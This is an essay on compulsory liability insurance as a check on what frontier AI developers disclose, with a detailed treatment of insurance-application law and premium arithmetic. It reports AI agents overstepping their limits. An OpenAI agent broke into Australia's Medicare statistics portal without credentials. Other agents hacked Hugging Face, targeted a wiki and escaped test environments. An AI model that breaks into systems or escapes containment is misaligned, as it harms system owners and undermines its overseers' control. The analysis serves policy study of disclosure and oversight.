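# Compulsory liability insurance as a check on what AI developers disclose

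## Liability insurance and the problem of unreported AI risk

Liability insurance pays the damages that a policyholder owes to other people. Most businesses buy it by choice, but the law requires it of drivers in most countries and of companies that run nuclear power plants. An insurance mandate is a law that forbids an activity unless the operator carries a set amount of cover. Several scholars want one for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

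Compulsory insurance can provide money for victims and also help uncover risks that developers don't report. An insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe has a motive to check a developer's safety claims before it sells the policy. In many cases it can also rescind the policy, which means canceling it from the beginning, if the applicant misstated something important. That threat gives developers a reason to answer the insurer's questions accurately. Governments and the public mostly have neither the access to check these claims nor a similar threat, as an incident in Australia in 2026 showed.

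### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and this one ran without the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages later tabled in parliament to give a timeline of what followed. The agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. It had no account or password, but it made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found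 no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. The breach apparently went unnoticed for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then knew about it at least 29 days before Australia did.

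The first gap might easily have lasted longer. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its past training incidents. It began that review after the news that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a US technology firm. The Australian government's own systems had missed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promising that investigators would look into why. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the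 facts before it told anyone.

That sounds more like muddle than concealment, though the explanation comes from the company too. A second episode looks worse. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the episode, in which a swarm of its agents had targeted a wiki, only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any company lawyers had pressured employees, which is narrower than denying that executives had. In a statement on the wiki carried in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency around unintended AI*, the company said that its disclosure practices needed to expand and that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour.

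KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon telling the Australian hearing that OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for "our voluntary actions". OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone, and both said they would welcome a law on the matter, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Albanese's government plans to introduce one in 2027, along with a regulator that can impose penalties. Practice has improved in the meantime. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and it told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. Anthropic says it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no break-ins to Australian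 government systems. Nobody outside the two companies can confirm these statements, though they may all be true.

### How a liability policy works

An insurer initially knows about as little as the Australian government did, but it has bargaining power because it can refuse to sell a policy until the developer answers its questions.

The developer first describes its business, precautions and past incidents in an application. The insurer then underwrites the policy, which means assessing the risk and deciding whether to offer cover, at what price and on what terms. Underwriting can involve outside experts and inspections, but often involves much less. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers covering cyberattacks usually rely on a long questionnaire that the applicant fills out itself. A false answer that would have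 changed the insurer's decision or price is a material misrepresentation.

If the insurer offers cover, it sets a premium. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that it sees a 1% chance each year of a claim that would use up a $100 million policy. Leaving aside smaller claims, the expected payout is 0.01 × $100 million, or $1 million a year, and the premium will be that sum plus expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty. Now suppose the developer's agents have already broken into somebody's server, and an insurer who knew this would put the chance at 3%, which raises the expected payout to $3 million. By keeping quiet, the developer saves about $2 million a year, and an insurer that doesn't find out loses money on the policy on average.

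An applicant can answer the question only from what it knows. If OpenAI had applied for cover in July 2026, it could have honestly answered that it knew of no breach at Medicare. To learn of the breach, an insurer would have had to require the kind of search through old training runs that OpenAI later did on its own.

The policy divides a loss between the developer and the insurer. The developer pays the first part of any loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to the policy limit. Suppose the deductible is $5 million and the insurer covers up to $100 million above it. If a court awards $60 million against the developer, the developer pays $5 million and the insurer pays $55 million. If the court awards $300 million, the insurer pays $100 million and the developer owes the other $200 million, including the deductible, which it may not be able to pay.

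Exclusions take whole categories of loss out of a policy. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, cites a Financial Times report that the large insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for government permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, told the newspaper that people in the industry see the technology as too much of a "black box". These requests mostly concern businesses that use AI, but a developer's policy can contain similar exclusions, and an insurer has no reason to ask about catastrophic cases that its policy excludes.

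A claim starts when somebody sues the policyholder or demands payment. The policyholder must tell its insurer promptly, and many policies also require, or at least allow, notice of an event that looks likely to lead to a lawsuit. The insurer investigates, typically pays for the defence, and pays any settlement or judgment up to the limit, unless it finds that an exclusion applies or that the application was false. These notices are private, and an insurer might hear of a break-in well before the owner of the server does.

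Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. The company that sells the $100 million policy might keep $10 million of the risk and pay reinsurers to carry the other $90 million. Reinsurance works best when losses happen at different times and in different places. AI losses might come all at once because so many businesses depend on a handful of models. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the prospect of one enormous, interconnected loss to make insurers wary of selling large policies.

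### What can go wrong with the incentives

Insurance can weaken the incentive to take care because someone else pays for the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. A developer with generous cover may skip an expensive containment test it would have run if its own money were at stake. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, observes that the hazard grows with the policy limit. (Cristian Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the subject, though he states that the firm did not fund the article.) Insurers try to counter the hazard by setting deductibles, fitting premiums to the individual customer, monitoring customers, and refusing cover to companies that will not adopt specified precautions. Insurance reduces harm on balance only if these measures outweigh the carelessness that the cover produces.

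Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy insurance most eagerly. If every developer pays the same price, the one whose staff have seen its agents escape test environments has the most to gain from a policy. The insurer's remedy is again to find out which developers are riskier. That is hard without data on past incidents, and secrecy hampers insurers as much as governments. Schwarcz and Wolff point to the early cyber insurance market, in which most policies covered only breaches of personal data. State laws required companies to report those breaches, so insurers had at least some figures. Companies seldom had to report ransomware or espionage, and mostly kept them secret.

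A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award. A developer with $10 billion in assets loses $10 billion whether it causes $10 billion of harm or $100 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to care about the additional $90 billion. Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay damages, and would give the insurer a financial reason to care about the additional harm, at least up to the policy limit.

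The insurer has to be independent of the developer. Some businesses set up a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures, for ordinary reasons such as cost or a lack of cover elsewhere. But a captive is close to useless as a check on what its parent discloses. If OpenAI owned its insurer, the premium would move between two accounts of one corporate group, and the underwriters would be checking their own parent company.

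### Why insurance depends on liability

A liability policy pays what the policyholder legally owes. If a developer owes nothing for some kind of harm, its insurer can ignore that harm when setting the price. Weil and Arnold (2025), in a response to the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, objected on these grounds to a passage that seemed to treat insurance as an incentive in its own right. They wrote that companies have no reason to buy cover for the harm they do to others if they do not expect to be held liable.

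Requiring developers to buy liability insurance does not solve the problem. Weil and Arnold list several ways developers could escape liability for real harms: gaps in existing law, safe harbours (statutes that shield a company from lawsuits if it takes certain steps), federal law that overrides state law, or underenforcement. In each case, premiums would reflect successful lawsuits rather than the harm done.

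If the agent in the Medicare breach really touched no patient records, Australia's provable losses are probably not much more than the cost of investigation and repair, and a liability insurer would have had little to pay. In October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law, but liability policies generally do not pay criminal fines. An underwriter might still have raised the premium if it took the breach as a sign of worse to come, but only if it expected a worse incident to end in a judgment against OpenAI.

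### What developers are liable for in late 2026

In the United States, frontier AI developers are liable for harm mainly under ordinary tort law, which determines when one party must compensate another. Its rules are largely made by judges and differ by state. The most common claim is negligence, which requires the injured person to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. Each step is harder to prove with frontier AI than with a car crash. There is no settled standard of reasonable care in training a model, and a developer can cite its compliance with industry practice as evidence that it took enough. If a criminal misuses a model, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. And if the developer did take reasonable care but harm occurred anyway, a negligence claim fails, however large the damage. Strict liability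 for defective products avoids some of these difficulties, but American courts have not settled how far it applies to software.

Plaintiffs do sue over smaller harms. Riedenstein describes how Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel installer, sued Google for $110 million. The company claims it lost $24 million in sales in 2024 because of incorrect Google search results.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, S.B. 1047, which its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, later called "more of a liability-focused bill". In September 2025 Newsom signed S.B. 53, which requires large AI companies to report on their risks and safeguards. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, it caps the penalty at $1 million, even when an incident kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. In the billion-dollar case, the penalty is at most 0.1% of the damage. Victims can still bring tort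 suits, but a penalty that small would add almost nothing to what an insurer charges.

European law will become stricter under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. A person harmed by a defective product need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can also order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, they must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant can rebut the presumption. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a government agency or a company with a hacked server cannot. The directive may well not cover a model that a developer runs only internally, like the one that got into the Medicare portal, because the developer has not put it on the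 market. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have added protection for people harmed by AI, but the European Commission withdrew it, and the European Parliament declined in 2025 to challenge the decision.

Proposals for finding out what AI developers know about risk differ in how much they rely on insurers. Trout wants governments to make frontier developers buy cover against catastrophes, preferably from a single specialised insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders), and would bar pure captives. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers will be unable to measure or reduce most of the serious risks, and want legislators to require companies to report risks and incidents directly. Supporters of licensed auditors want government-authorised private bodies to check AI developers, whether or not the developers are insured.

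## How insurance law punishes a false application

Proposals that rely on insurers assume that a developer stands to lose a lot by misleading its insurer. How much it loses depends on the law of insurance applications, which differs between countries and among US states. The insurer and the developer can also agree on milder consequences than the law provides, and policyholders' lawyers urge their clients to ask for them.

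### From Carter v Boehm to the Insurance Act 2015

The English rules go back to a lawsuit over a fort. The economic historian Robin Pearson reconstructs the history of the case in *Carter v Boehm*. Roger Carter governed Fort Marlborough, an East India Company trading post in Sumatra. In September 1759 he and a colleague wrote confidentially to the company's directors that the fort could not hold out against the French. Six days later he asked his brother in London by letter to buy insurance against an enemy attack.

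Carter's brother bought the policy in May 1760 from an underwriter named Charles Boehm, and paid £400 for £10,000 of cover. The French had already taken the fort in April, but a ship from Sumatra needed at least six months to bring the news to London. Since the policy covered a full year from October 1759, Carter claimed. Boehm refused to pay because Carter had not told him how weak the fort was or that the French had considered attacking it in 1758.

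Lord Mansfield held in 1766 that good faith forbids either side to conceal what it "privately knows". But he found for Carter, the policyholder. People who dealt with India already knew that the fort was weak. The French had dropped their earlier plan to attack it, and Carter did not have to share his speculation about the future. Boehm, the insurer, could have asked about these things but did not. Mansfield thought that an insurer who sold a policy without asking questions, and later used the silence to escape a claim, would be using a rule against fraud to commit fraud.

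By the same reasoning, an underwriter in October 2026 could hardly complain that OpenAI had failed to mention the Hugging Face hack, which had been in the news for months. The Medicare breach, however, was not publicly known until OpenAI sent its email in September.

Parliament codified the duty of disclosure in the Marine Insurance Act 1906 and allowed insurers to respond to a breach only by voiding the whole policy. According to Fearnhead (2025), in *The Insurance Act 2015*, some businesses protected themselves by "data dumping", or sending the insurer all the information they had.

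The UK's *Insurance Act 2015* replaced these rules for business customers. An applicant must now make a "fair presentation" of the risk, which means disclosing every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer that it should ask more questions. A circumstance is material if it would influence whether a prudent insurer takes the risk and on what terms. The presentation must also be reasonably clear, so a developer could not comply by handing over a hundred million agent transcripts.

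The Act requires material statements of fact to be substantially correct, while a statement of expectation or belief only has to be made in good faith. A developer that denies a break-in it knows about has misstated a fact. But if it puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1%, it has given an opinion, and an insurer would have to prove that the developer did not believe it.

The punishment depends on the applicant's state of mind and on what the insurer would have done if the application had been accurate. *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, a schedule to the *Insurance Act 2015*, lets the insurer void the policy and keep the premium if it proves that the breach was deliberate or reckless. For any other breach, the insurer can void the policy only if it would have refused to sell one, and it must then return the premium. If it would have insisted on different terms, those terms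 apply. If it would have charged more, it can pay only a fraction of the claim, equal to the premium it charged divided by the premium it would have charged. The government's notes to the Act give the example of an insurer that charged £10,000 but would have charged £15,000, and so can cut the claim by a third.

Insurers still win many of these disputes. Fearnhead describes a 2021 case in which Berkshire Assets had not told its insurer, AXA, about criminal charges against a director. The charges had nothing to do with his role at the company, and prosecutors later dropped them. AXA could void the policy anyway, because its internal guidelines showed that it would not have sold the policy if it had known about the charges. An insurer new to frontier AI may have no such guidelines, and would find it harder to prove what it would have done.

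### The American test

In the United States, each state has its own rules. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarised them in 2018 in a Restatement of the law of liability insurance, which courts may follow or ignore. *Insurance Law Between Commercial Law and Consumer Law* (He and Chen, 2021) explains that, under the Restatement, an insurer can rescind a policy if the application contained an incorrect statement of fact, the statement was material, and the insurer reasonably relied on it. A statement is material if a reasonable insurer, knowing the truth, would have refused the policy or sold it only on substantially different terms. Reasonable reliance means that this insurer would have done the same, and that it did not overlook something a reasonable insurer would have caught.

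An insurer can rescind a policy even if the applicant did not lie. An earlier draft would have allowed rescission only for intentional or reckless misstatements. After an honest mistake, the insurer would have paid the claim and collected the premium it should have charged. The Institute dropped this proposal because the case law did not support it, and the merits remain in dispute. Supporters of the strict rule argue that an applicant knows its own history and can check its answers more easily than an insurer can. Critics reply that taking away all cover over an innocent error is harsh, and that insurers who must pay for such errors have a reason to investigate before they sell. The strict rule seems preferable for frontier AI because the developer holds nearly all the evidence and an outsider would struggle to prove what its staff believed.

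The Restatement does not require the misstatement to have caused the loss. If a developer falsely claimed to run containment tests, and a criminal then used its model in a way that no containment test would have prevented, the insurer could still rescind the policy. He and Chen report two reasons. First, requiring causation would punish only misstatements that happened to matter later. Second, where causes are hard to prove, honest policyholders would pay for the claims of dishonest ones.

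States differ on what an insurer must prove. In a life insurance case summarised in the law firm Cozen O'Connor's survey of state rules, a Kansas court required proof that the false statement actually contributed to the event insured against. In Texas the insurer usually has to show an intent to deceive, which Claims Journal (2010) calls the hardest element to establish. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, favours insurers. Under its Insurance Code, as quoted by IRMI, concealment, "whether intentional or unintentional", entitles the injured party to rescind.

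### Representations, warranties and conditions

The consequences of a false statement also depend on where it appears in the contract. In an application, a sentence such as "We test every new model for attempts to escape its test environment before our staff use it" is ordinarily a representation, a statement that helps persuade the insurer to sell the policy. The insurer has a remedy only if the representation was false and material.

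The same sentence can be a warranty, a promise within the policy that something is true or will stay true. English insurers once used "basis of contract" clauses to turn every answer on the application form into a warranty. According to the insurance broker Marsh, even a trivial breach, or one unrelated to the loss, then freed the insurer completely. A developer that skipped the test for one harmless model would have lost its cover for everything else.

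A condition precedent is something the policyholder must do before the insurer has to pay, such as reporting an incident within 30 days. If the policyholder doesn't do it, the insurer can refuse to pay without showing that it would have priced the policy differently.

The 2015 Act abolished basis clauses. Under the Act, a breach of warranty only suspends cover until the policyholder puts it right, and insurers cannot rely on a breach that could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. But breaking a strict term can still defeat a claim. In *Lonham v Scotbeef*, which Fearnhead describes, the policy required the policyholder to trade only on standard terms that it had declared to its insurer. In 2025 the Court of Appeal held that the policyholder had broken this requirement and not put it right, so the insurer did not have to pay.

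### Travelers v. International Control Services

A company can lose its policy over a wrong answer on its application, as an American dispute over cyber insurance shows. International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer with 150 employees, applied to the insurer Travelers in early 2022. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that hackers had broken into ICS in December 2020 using an administrator's username and password. ICS told Travelers about the attack and said it had since improved its security.

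Travelers asked about multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, such as a code sent to a phone. ICS answered that it required this for "administrative or privileged access". Its chief executive signed a separate attestation, which, according to JD Supra, covered email, remote access, and administrative access to backups, network equipment and servers. Travelers issued a policy with a $1 million limit, starting on 4 April 2022.

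In May, hackers got into an ICS server and installed ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. After ICS reported the attack, Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall. Travelers refunded the premium and sued on 6 July, arguing that it would not have issued the policy had it known.

On 26 August, 51 days after Travelers sued, the two companies jointly asked the court to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception", so no court decided who was right. As Insurance Journal reported, they agreed that nobody would have cover under the policy for any past, present or future claim, and each side paid its own legal costs.

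ICS might have had a decent defence. The law firm Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* points out that the question on the main application never mentioned servers. The attestation did mention them, but a password combined with a security badge for the server room could count as multi-factor authentication. The signature blocks also asked the signer to certify the answers only to the best of his knowledge and belief. Under the Illinois Supreme Court's decision in *Golden Rule v. Schwartz*, this wording could have required Travelers to prove that the signer knew the answers were false. Normally an Illinois insurer can win by showing that the falsehood was material.

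The case is somewhat encouraging for people who want insurers to check AI developers. Travelers uncovered the problem within weeks once it had a reason to look. Before that, it had relied on a signed form, which is the weakness Schwarcz and Wolff describe in insurers' questionnaires. The question also had a fairly simple answer that an investigator could verify by looking at the server. "Do you have adequate safeguards against your agents escaping?" would be much harder to litigate.

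### What AI applicants tell insurers, and how their lawyers limit the threat

Insurers have begun to ask AI companies for more technical evidence. An interviewer in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* lists bias test records, human oversight protocols, evaluation results, and model cards (developers' descriptions of what a model can do and how they tested it). The interview concerns AI companies in general, so it doesn't show that insurers ask frontier developers for enough evidence to judge a catastrophic risk.

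Such documents could give an insurer ample material for a later rescission, but they could also weaken its case. Under the UK Act, an applicant need not volunteer what the insurer already knows, or information in its files that the underwriter could easily find. If a developer sends 400 pages of evaluation results, and a table on page 312 shows an agent escaping its test environment, the two sides could dispute whether the underwriter should have noticed it.

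In the same interview, David Halbreich, who represents policyholders at the law firm Reed Smith, gives AI companies advice that would take away much of the insurer's leverage. He recommends adding requirements of materiality and of knowledge or intent, so that minor errors and honest mistakes carry no penalty. He also recommends severability, which confines the consequences of a false statement to the people responsible for it. The company itself would lose cover only if certain named individuals knew the statement was false. Finally, he says the policy should specify that it cannot be rescinded in full because of misstatements in the application.

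Halbreich also suggests that risk managers attest to which policies their company has, which is easier than attesting to whether people follow them, and try to limit the statement to what they personally know. Each piece of advice is reasonable for a company that fears losing its cover over an employee's mistake. But together they would let a developer keep its insurance after a false application, as long as the few people named in the contract did not know it was false.

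British policyholders can also use a clause drafted by Airmic, an association of UK risk managers. If a company's application was incomplete, the company pays the extra premium it should have paid, and the insurer doesn't reduce the claim. This is fair to someone who forgot a detail, but it means the company pays the full premium only if it has a claim and the insurer discovers the omission.

How many of these terms a frontier developer could get would depend on its bargaining power and on whether an insurance mandate prescribed the policy's wording. Some US states restrict rescission of car insurance to protect victims, according to FORC, and a mandate for AI developers might do the same.

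### When lying pays

As an illustration, suppose a developer must buy $500 million of cover for one year. It is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average costs, and it could pay $500 million itself. Any claim would use up the whole policy. The insurer charges the expected payout plus a 20% loading for expenses, profit and uncertainty.

The developer's agents have repeatedly broken out of test environments, and the true chance of a claim is 4%. The developer denies the incidents, so the insurer puts the chance at 1% and charges a premium of 0.01 × $500 million × 1.2, or $6 million. An honest application would have led to a premium of 0.04 × $500 million × 1.2, or $24 million, so the developer saves $18 million by lying.

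The developer bears the loss itself if there is a claim and the insurer then proves the lie. If *q* is the chance of proof after a claim, the developer's expected uncovered loss is 0.04 × $500 million × *q*, or $20 million × *q*. Lying therefore pays if *q* is below 18/20, or 90%.

In general, the developer saves (1 + loading) × (true probability − stated probability) × limit. It expects to lose *q* × true probability × limit. The limit cancels out, and lying pays when

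*q* < (1 + loading) × (1 − stated probability / true probability)

A larger policy therefore doesn't make the threat any stronger in this model. Rescission costs the developer more, but so does an honest premium.

A higher loading makes lying more attractive, because the liar avoids the loading as well as the expected payout. At a 50% loading, the premium is $30 million with an honest application and $7.5 million with a false one. The lie saves $22.5 million and costs at most $20 million in expected losses, so it is profitable even if the insurer is certain to prove it. Insurers tend to charge high loadings for risks they don't understand well, such as frontier AI.

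A small lie is less likely to be worth the risk than a big one. If the developer had persuaded the insurer that the chance was 3%, the condition would be *q* < 1.2 × 0.25, or 30%. Rescission cancels the whole policy whether the lie is small or big, but a big lie saves the developer more.

A firm like this would never voluntarily buy cover at a 20% loading, because it could expect to pay less by covering its own losses. The example therefore fits a developer that buys insurance because the law requires it to. With the loading back at 20%, changing the other assumptions gives the following results.

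| Change to the example | Expected cost of lying | Lying pays if *q* is |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20m × *q* | below 90% |
| The insurer refunds the $6m premium when it rescinds | $19.76m × *q* | below 91% |
| Proof of fraud costs the developer another $100m | $24m × *q* | below 75% |
| The developer is risk-averse and counts each uncovered dollar as $1.50 | $30m × *q* | below 60% |
| The developer can pay only $100m | $4m × *q* | anything |
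| UK law, and the insurer cannot prove that the falsehood was deliberate or reckless | $15m × *q* | anything |
| The same, with Airmic's clause in the policy | $0.72m × *q* | anything |

A premium refund hardly matters, because the liar gets it only in the unlikely event of a claim. Fraud liability matters more. According to *Rescission of Insurance Policies*, an applicant commits common-law fraud if it lies in an application to get insurance it knows it could not otherwise have. The $100 million in the table is invented, but it could represent damages, fines and lost customers. An executive who signs the form may also fear for their own career or liberty, and so be more honest than the company's financial incentives would suggest.

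Risk aversion also strengthens the threat, though perhaps not by much for the largest developers, which could survive a loss of $500 million. Possible insolvency weakens the threat, because a developer with only $100 million to lose saves $18 million by lying and has an expected loss of at most $4 million. If the insurer proves the lie, the victims do not receive the remaining $400 million.

The UK figures come from the rule on reduced claims. The insurer charged a quarter of the right premium, so it pays a quarter of the claim, and the developer bears the remaining $375 million. An understatement of any size is then profitable at any positive loading. The Act would stop this only where the insurer could prove that the developer had acted deliberately or recklessly, or that the insurer would have refused the risk at any price.

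That last possibility matters more under a mandate. Travelers said it would have turned ICS down had it known the truth. If every insurer would turn down an honest frontier developer, and the law forbade it to operate without insurance, a developer that lied would be doing so to save its business, and $18 million would matter little by comparison. Being found out would also be worse, because the developer would lose both its cover and its right to operate.

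### Whether the duty to disclose discourages testing

The developer in the example knows about its runaway agents. Suppose instead that it only wonders whether they could break out, and could find out by running a test. If it runs the test and finds a problem it can't fix, it has to disclose the result and pay $18 million more in premium. If it doesn't run the test, it can truthfully say it knows of no problem, pay $6 million and keep its cover.

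Without insurance, the developer would have a good reason to find out whether its system has a flaw. A fix that reduced the annual chance of a $500 million loss from 4% to 1% would save it an average of $15 million a year. With insurance, that saving goes to the insurer until the premium changes. The developer may prefer strategic ignorance, which means avoiding information because having it would put the developer at a disadvantage.

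A duty to disclose only known facts encourages applicants to stay uninformed. *The Doctrine of Uberrima Fides in Insurance Law*, whose title uses the Latin for "utmost good faith", interprets Mansfield's rule as applying only to facts that the applicant privately knows and the insurer has no reason to suspect. Knowledge qualifiers of the kind Halbreich recommends have a similar effect. A chief executive who has heard of no problems can sign the form honestly, and so has some reason not to ask about them.

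The *Insurance Act 2015* goes further than Mansfield. It treats a company as knowing what its senior managers and the people responsible for its insurance know, and the company "ought to know" whatever a reasonable search of the information available to it would have revealed. According to the government's notes to the Act, the search may include asking staff and agents, and may extend to information that outsiders hold. The Act also covers "blind eye" knowledge, where a manager suspects something and deliberately avoids confirming it.

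These rules would cover much of what frontier developers have failed to report. If employees knew for weeks that OpenAI's agents had targeted a wiki, as some told Reuters, a company in that position applying for insurance in Britain could not defend its silence by saying that nobody had asked. The Medicare breach is less clear. Evidence of it was presumably in OpenAI's records from 19 June, but a court might not have expected an applicant in July to search its old training runs. It would be easier to expect this now that OpenAI and Anthropic have both searched their records. According to the notes, however, a search may not be expected to produce an employee's admission of their own negligence, so an engineer who set up a test environment badly might stay silent without putting the company in breach.

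But the duty is only to search existing information, and a test that nobody ran produces none. The rule on blind-eye knowledge helps the insurer only if somebody suspected a problem. It would apply to a developer that canceled a test because it feared the result, if the insurer could prove that was the reason, but not to a developer that never thought of the test.

The duty also applies only before the contract is made and at each renewal. A developer might train a far more dangerous model in the third month of a one-year policy and have no duty under the Act to disclose it until renewal. An insurer that wanted to know sooner would have to make reporting a condition of the policy.

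An insurer could ask which tests a developer has run on its model and charge more if any are missing. If it assumed a 4% chance of a claim for any model without a containment test, a developer that hadn't run one would pay $24 million, and a good result could only lower that premium. Developers would no longer save on premiums by skipping tests, but the insurer would have to know which tests to ask about.

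## The case for compulsory catastrophe insurance

Supporters of compulsory cover expect insurers to work out which tests to ask about, because an insurer that doesn't will lose money. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) bases a whole system of AI governance on that expectation. Gabriel Weil is a law professor at the University of Houston and one of the two authors who commented on California's draft report. He would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and leave most judgments about their safety to the insurers.

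### A charge on opacity

An insurer loses money on claims if it prices a risk too low and loses customers if it prices it too high. Weil thinks this makes insurers more reliable judges than auditors whom the developers choose and pay. An insurer could hire the same specialists as an auditor, but they would be working for a company that loses money when they are wrong. He points to UL, the American product-testing laboratory, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who had to pay when buildings burned.

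Nobody has loss records for AI catastrophes, so insurers would have to set premiums from what they can observe beforehand. Weil lists the computing power used to train a model, the results of capability and safety evaluations, and how widely the developer deploys it. Insurers would charge extra where the evidence is ambiguous. He calls this surcharge a "tax on opacity and misalignment", and thinks developers could reduce it most quickly by making their risks easier to assess.

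Suppose an insurer knows only that a developer's chance of a $500 million claim is between 1% and 5% a year. To be safe, it prices the policy as if the chance were 4%, which comes to $20 million before expenses. The developer then lets outside evaluators examine its containment, and the insurer narrows the range to between 1% and 2%. It now prices the policy at 2% and charges $10 million. The developer saves $10 million a year without changing anything about its models, so it could pay the evaluators several million and still save money.

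Weil proposes one-year policies that cover all of a developer's operations. Some changes would require the insurer to underwrite the developer again before the year ended. His examples are a new frontier training run, the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up, which let anyone run and modify it), and capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated. This would close the gap that the UK's Insurance Act leaves between renewals, at least for changes listed in the policy.

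The government would have two fairly simple jobs, setting the minimum cover and checking that insurers were solvent and treated customers properly. Weil says neither requires officials to judge which models are safe. That seems a little optimistic. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024), an earlier version of the proposal, called for the required cover to increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, which somebody would have to measure. A developer could not deploy a model if it could neither get affordable insurance nor persuade its investors to put up enough capital to self-insure.

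### When silence gives a developer away

If the evaluators in the example had instead found that the chance of a claim was 5%, the premium would have risen to $25 million. A developer that expects an evaluation to raise its premium has no reason to agree to one, unless the insurer already treats its reluctance as a sign of high risk. Economists have an argument, known as unravelling, for why an insurer would do so.

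Suppose five developers have yearly chances of a $500 million claim of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each knows its own figure and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing. The insurer charges a developer that proves its figure its own expected payout, and charges each developer that stays silent the average expected payout of the silent group.

| Developers still silent | Their average chance | Premium for staying silent | Next to speak, and what it then pays |
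|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3% | $15m | The 1% developer, $5m |
| 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% | 3.5% | $17.5m | The 2% developer, $10m |
| 3%, 4%, 5% | 4% | $20m | The 3% developer, $15m |
| 4%, 5% | 4.5% | $22.5m | The 4% developer, $20m |
| 5% | 5% | $25m | Nobody gains by speaking |

Each developer that discloses its risks raises the premium for those that stay silent. Eventually, a developer that refuses to answer pays the same premium as one that admits to the worst risks.

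The argument assumes that developers can keep quiet but can't lie. The threat of rescission should prevent lying, but the earlier arithmetic showed that it often won't. The argument also works best if insurance is compulsory, because the 5% developer could otherwise go without a policy and tell the insurer nothing.

Unravelling stops early if proof is expensive. Suppose proving its risk figure costs each developer $3 million in fees and staff time. The three safest developers still prove theirs. But the 4% developer would pay $23 million in total if it proved its figure and $22.5 million if it didn't, so the two riskiest developers stay silent. Some facts about a model are also hard to prove however much a developer spends. If an agent makes no attempt to escape in 300 independent test runs, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that it tries less than about once in every 100 runs.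 That isn't very reassuring if the agent will run millions of times, because it could still try to escape tens of thousands of times.

Ignorance is a worse problem, because developers that know their risk is high can pass for developers that don't know their risk. Suppose there are five more developers that have never tested their models and whose average risk is 3%. If proof is free again, the original developers at 1%, 2% and 3% still prove their risk. The silent group now consists of the five developers that don't know their risk and two that do. Its average risk is about 3.4%, so each pays about $17 million. The 5% developer saves nearly $8 million by passing for an ignorant one, though the insurer could ask whether it has run the tests, and it would then have to lie to keep the saving.

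The insurer could again charge every untested developer the worst-case premium, here $25 million. But a competitor could win those developers' business by charging closer to $17 million. The remedy therefore works much better for an insurer with little competition.

If no developer can show what its models will do, an insurer can learn nothing from a developer's silence, and all developers pay the same surcharge. The surcharge may still be useful. Trout suspects that competition leads developers to deploy too much as well as too carelessly, and thinks that even crude pricing, based on things like the size of the business, would limit how much they deploy. But it wouldn't bring out the truth about any particular developer.

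### What the premium leaves out

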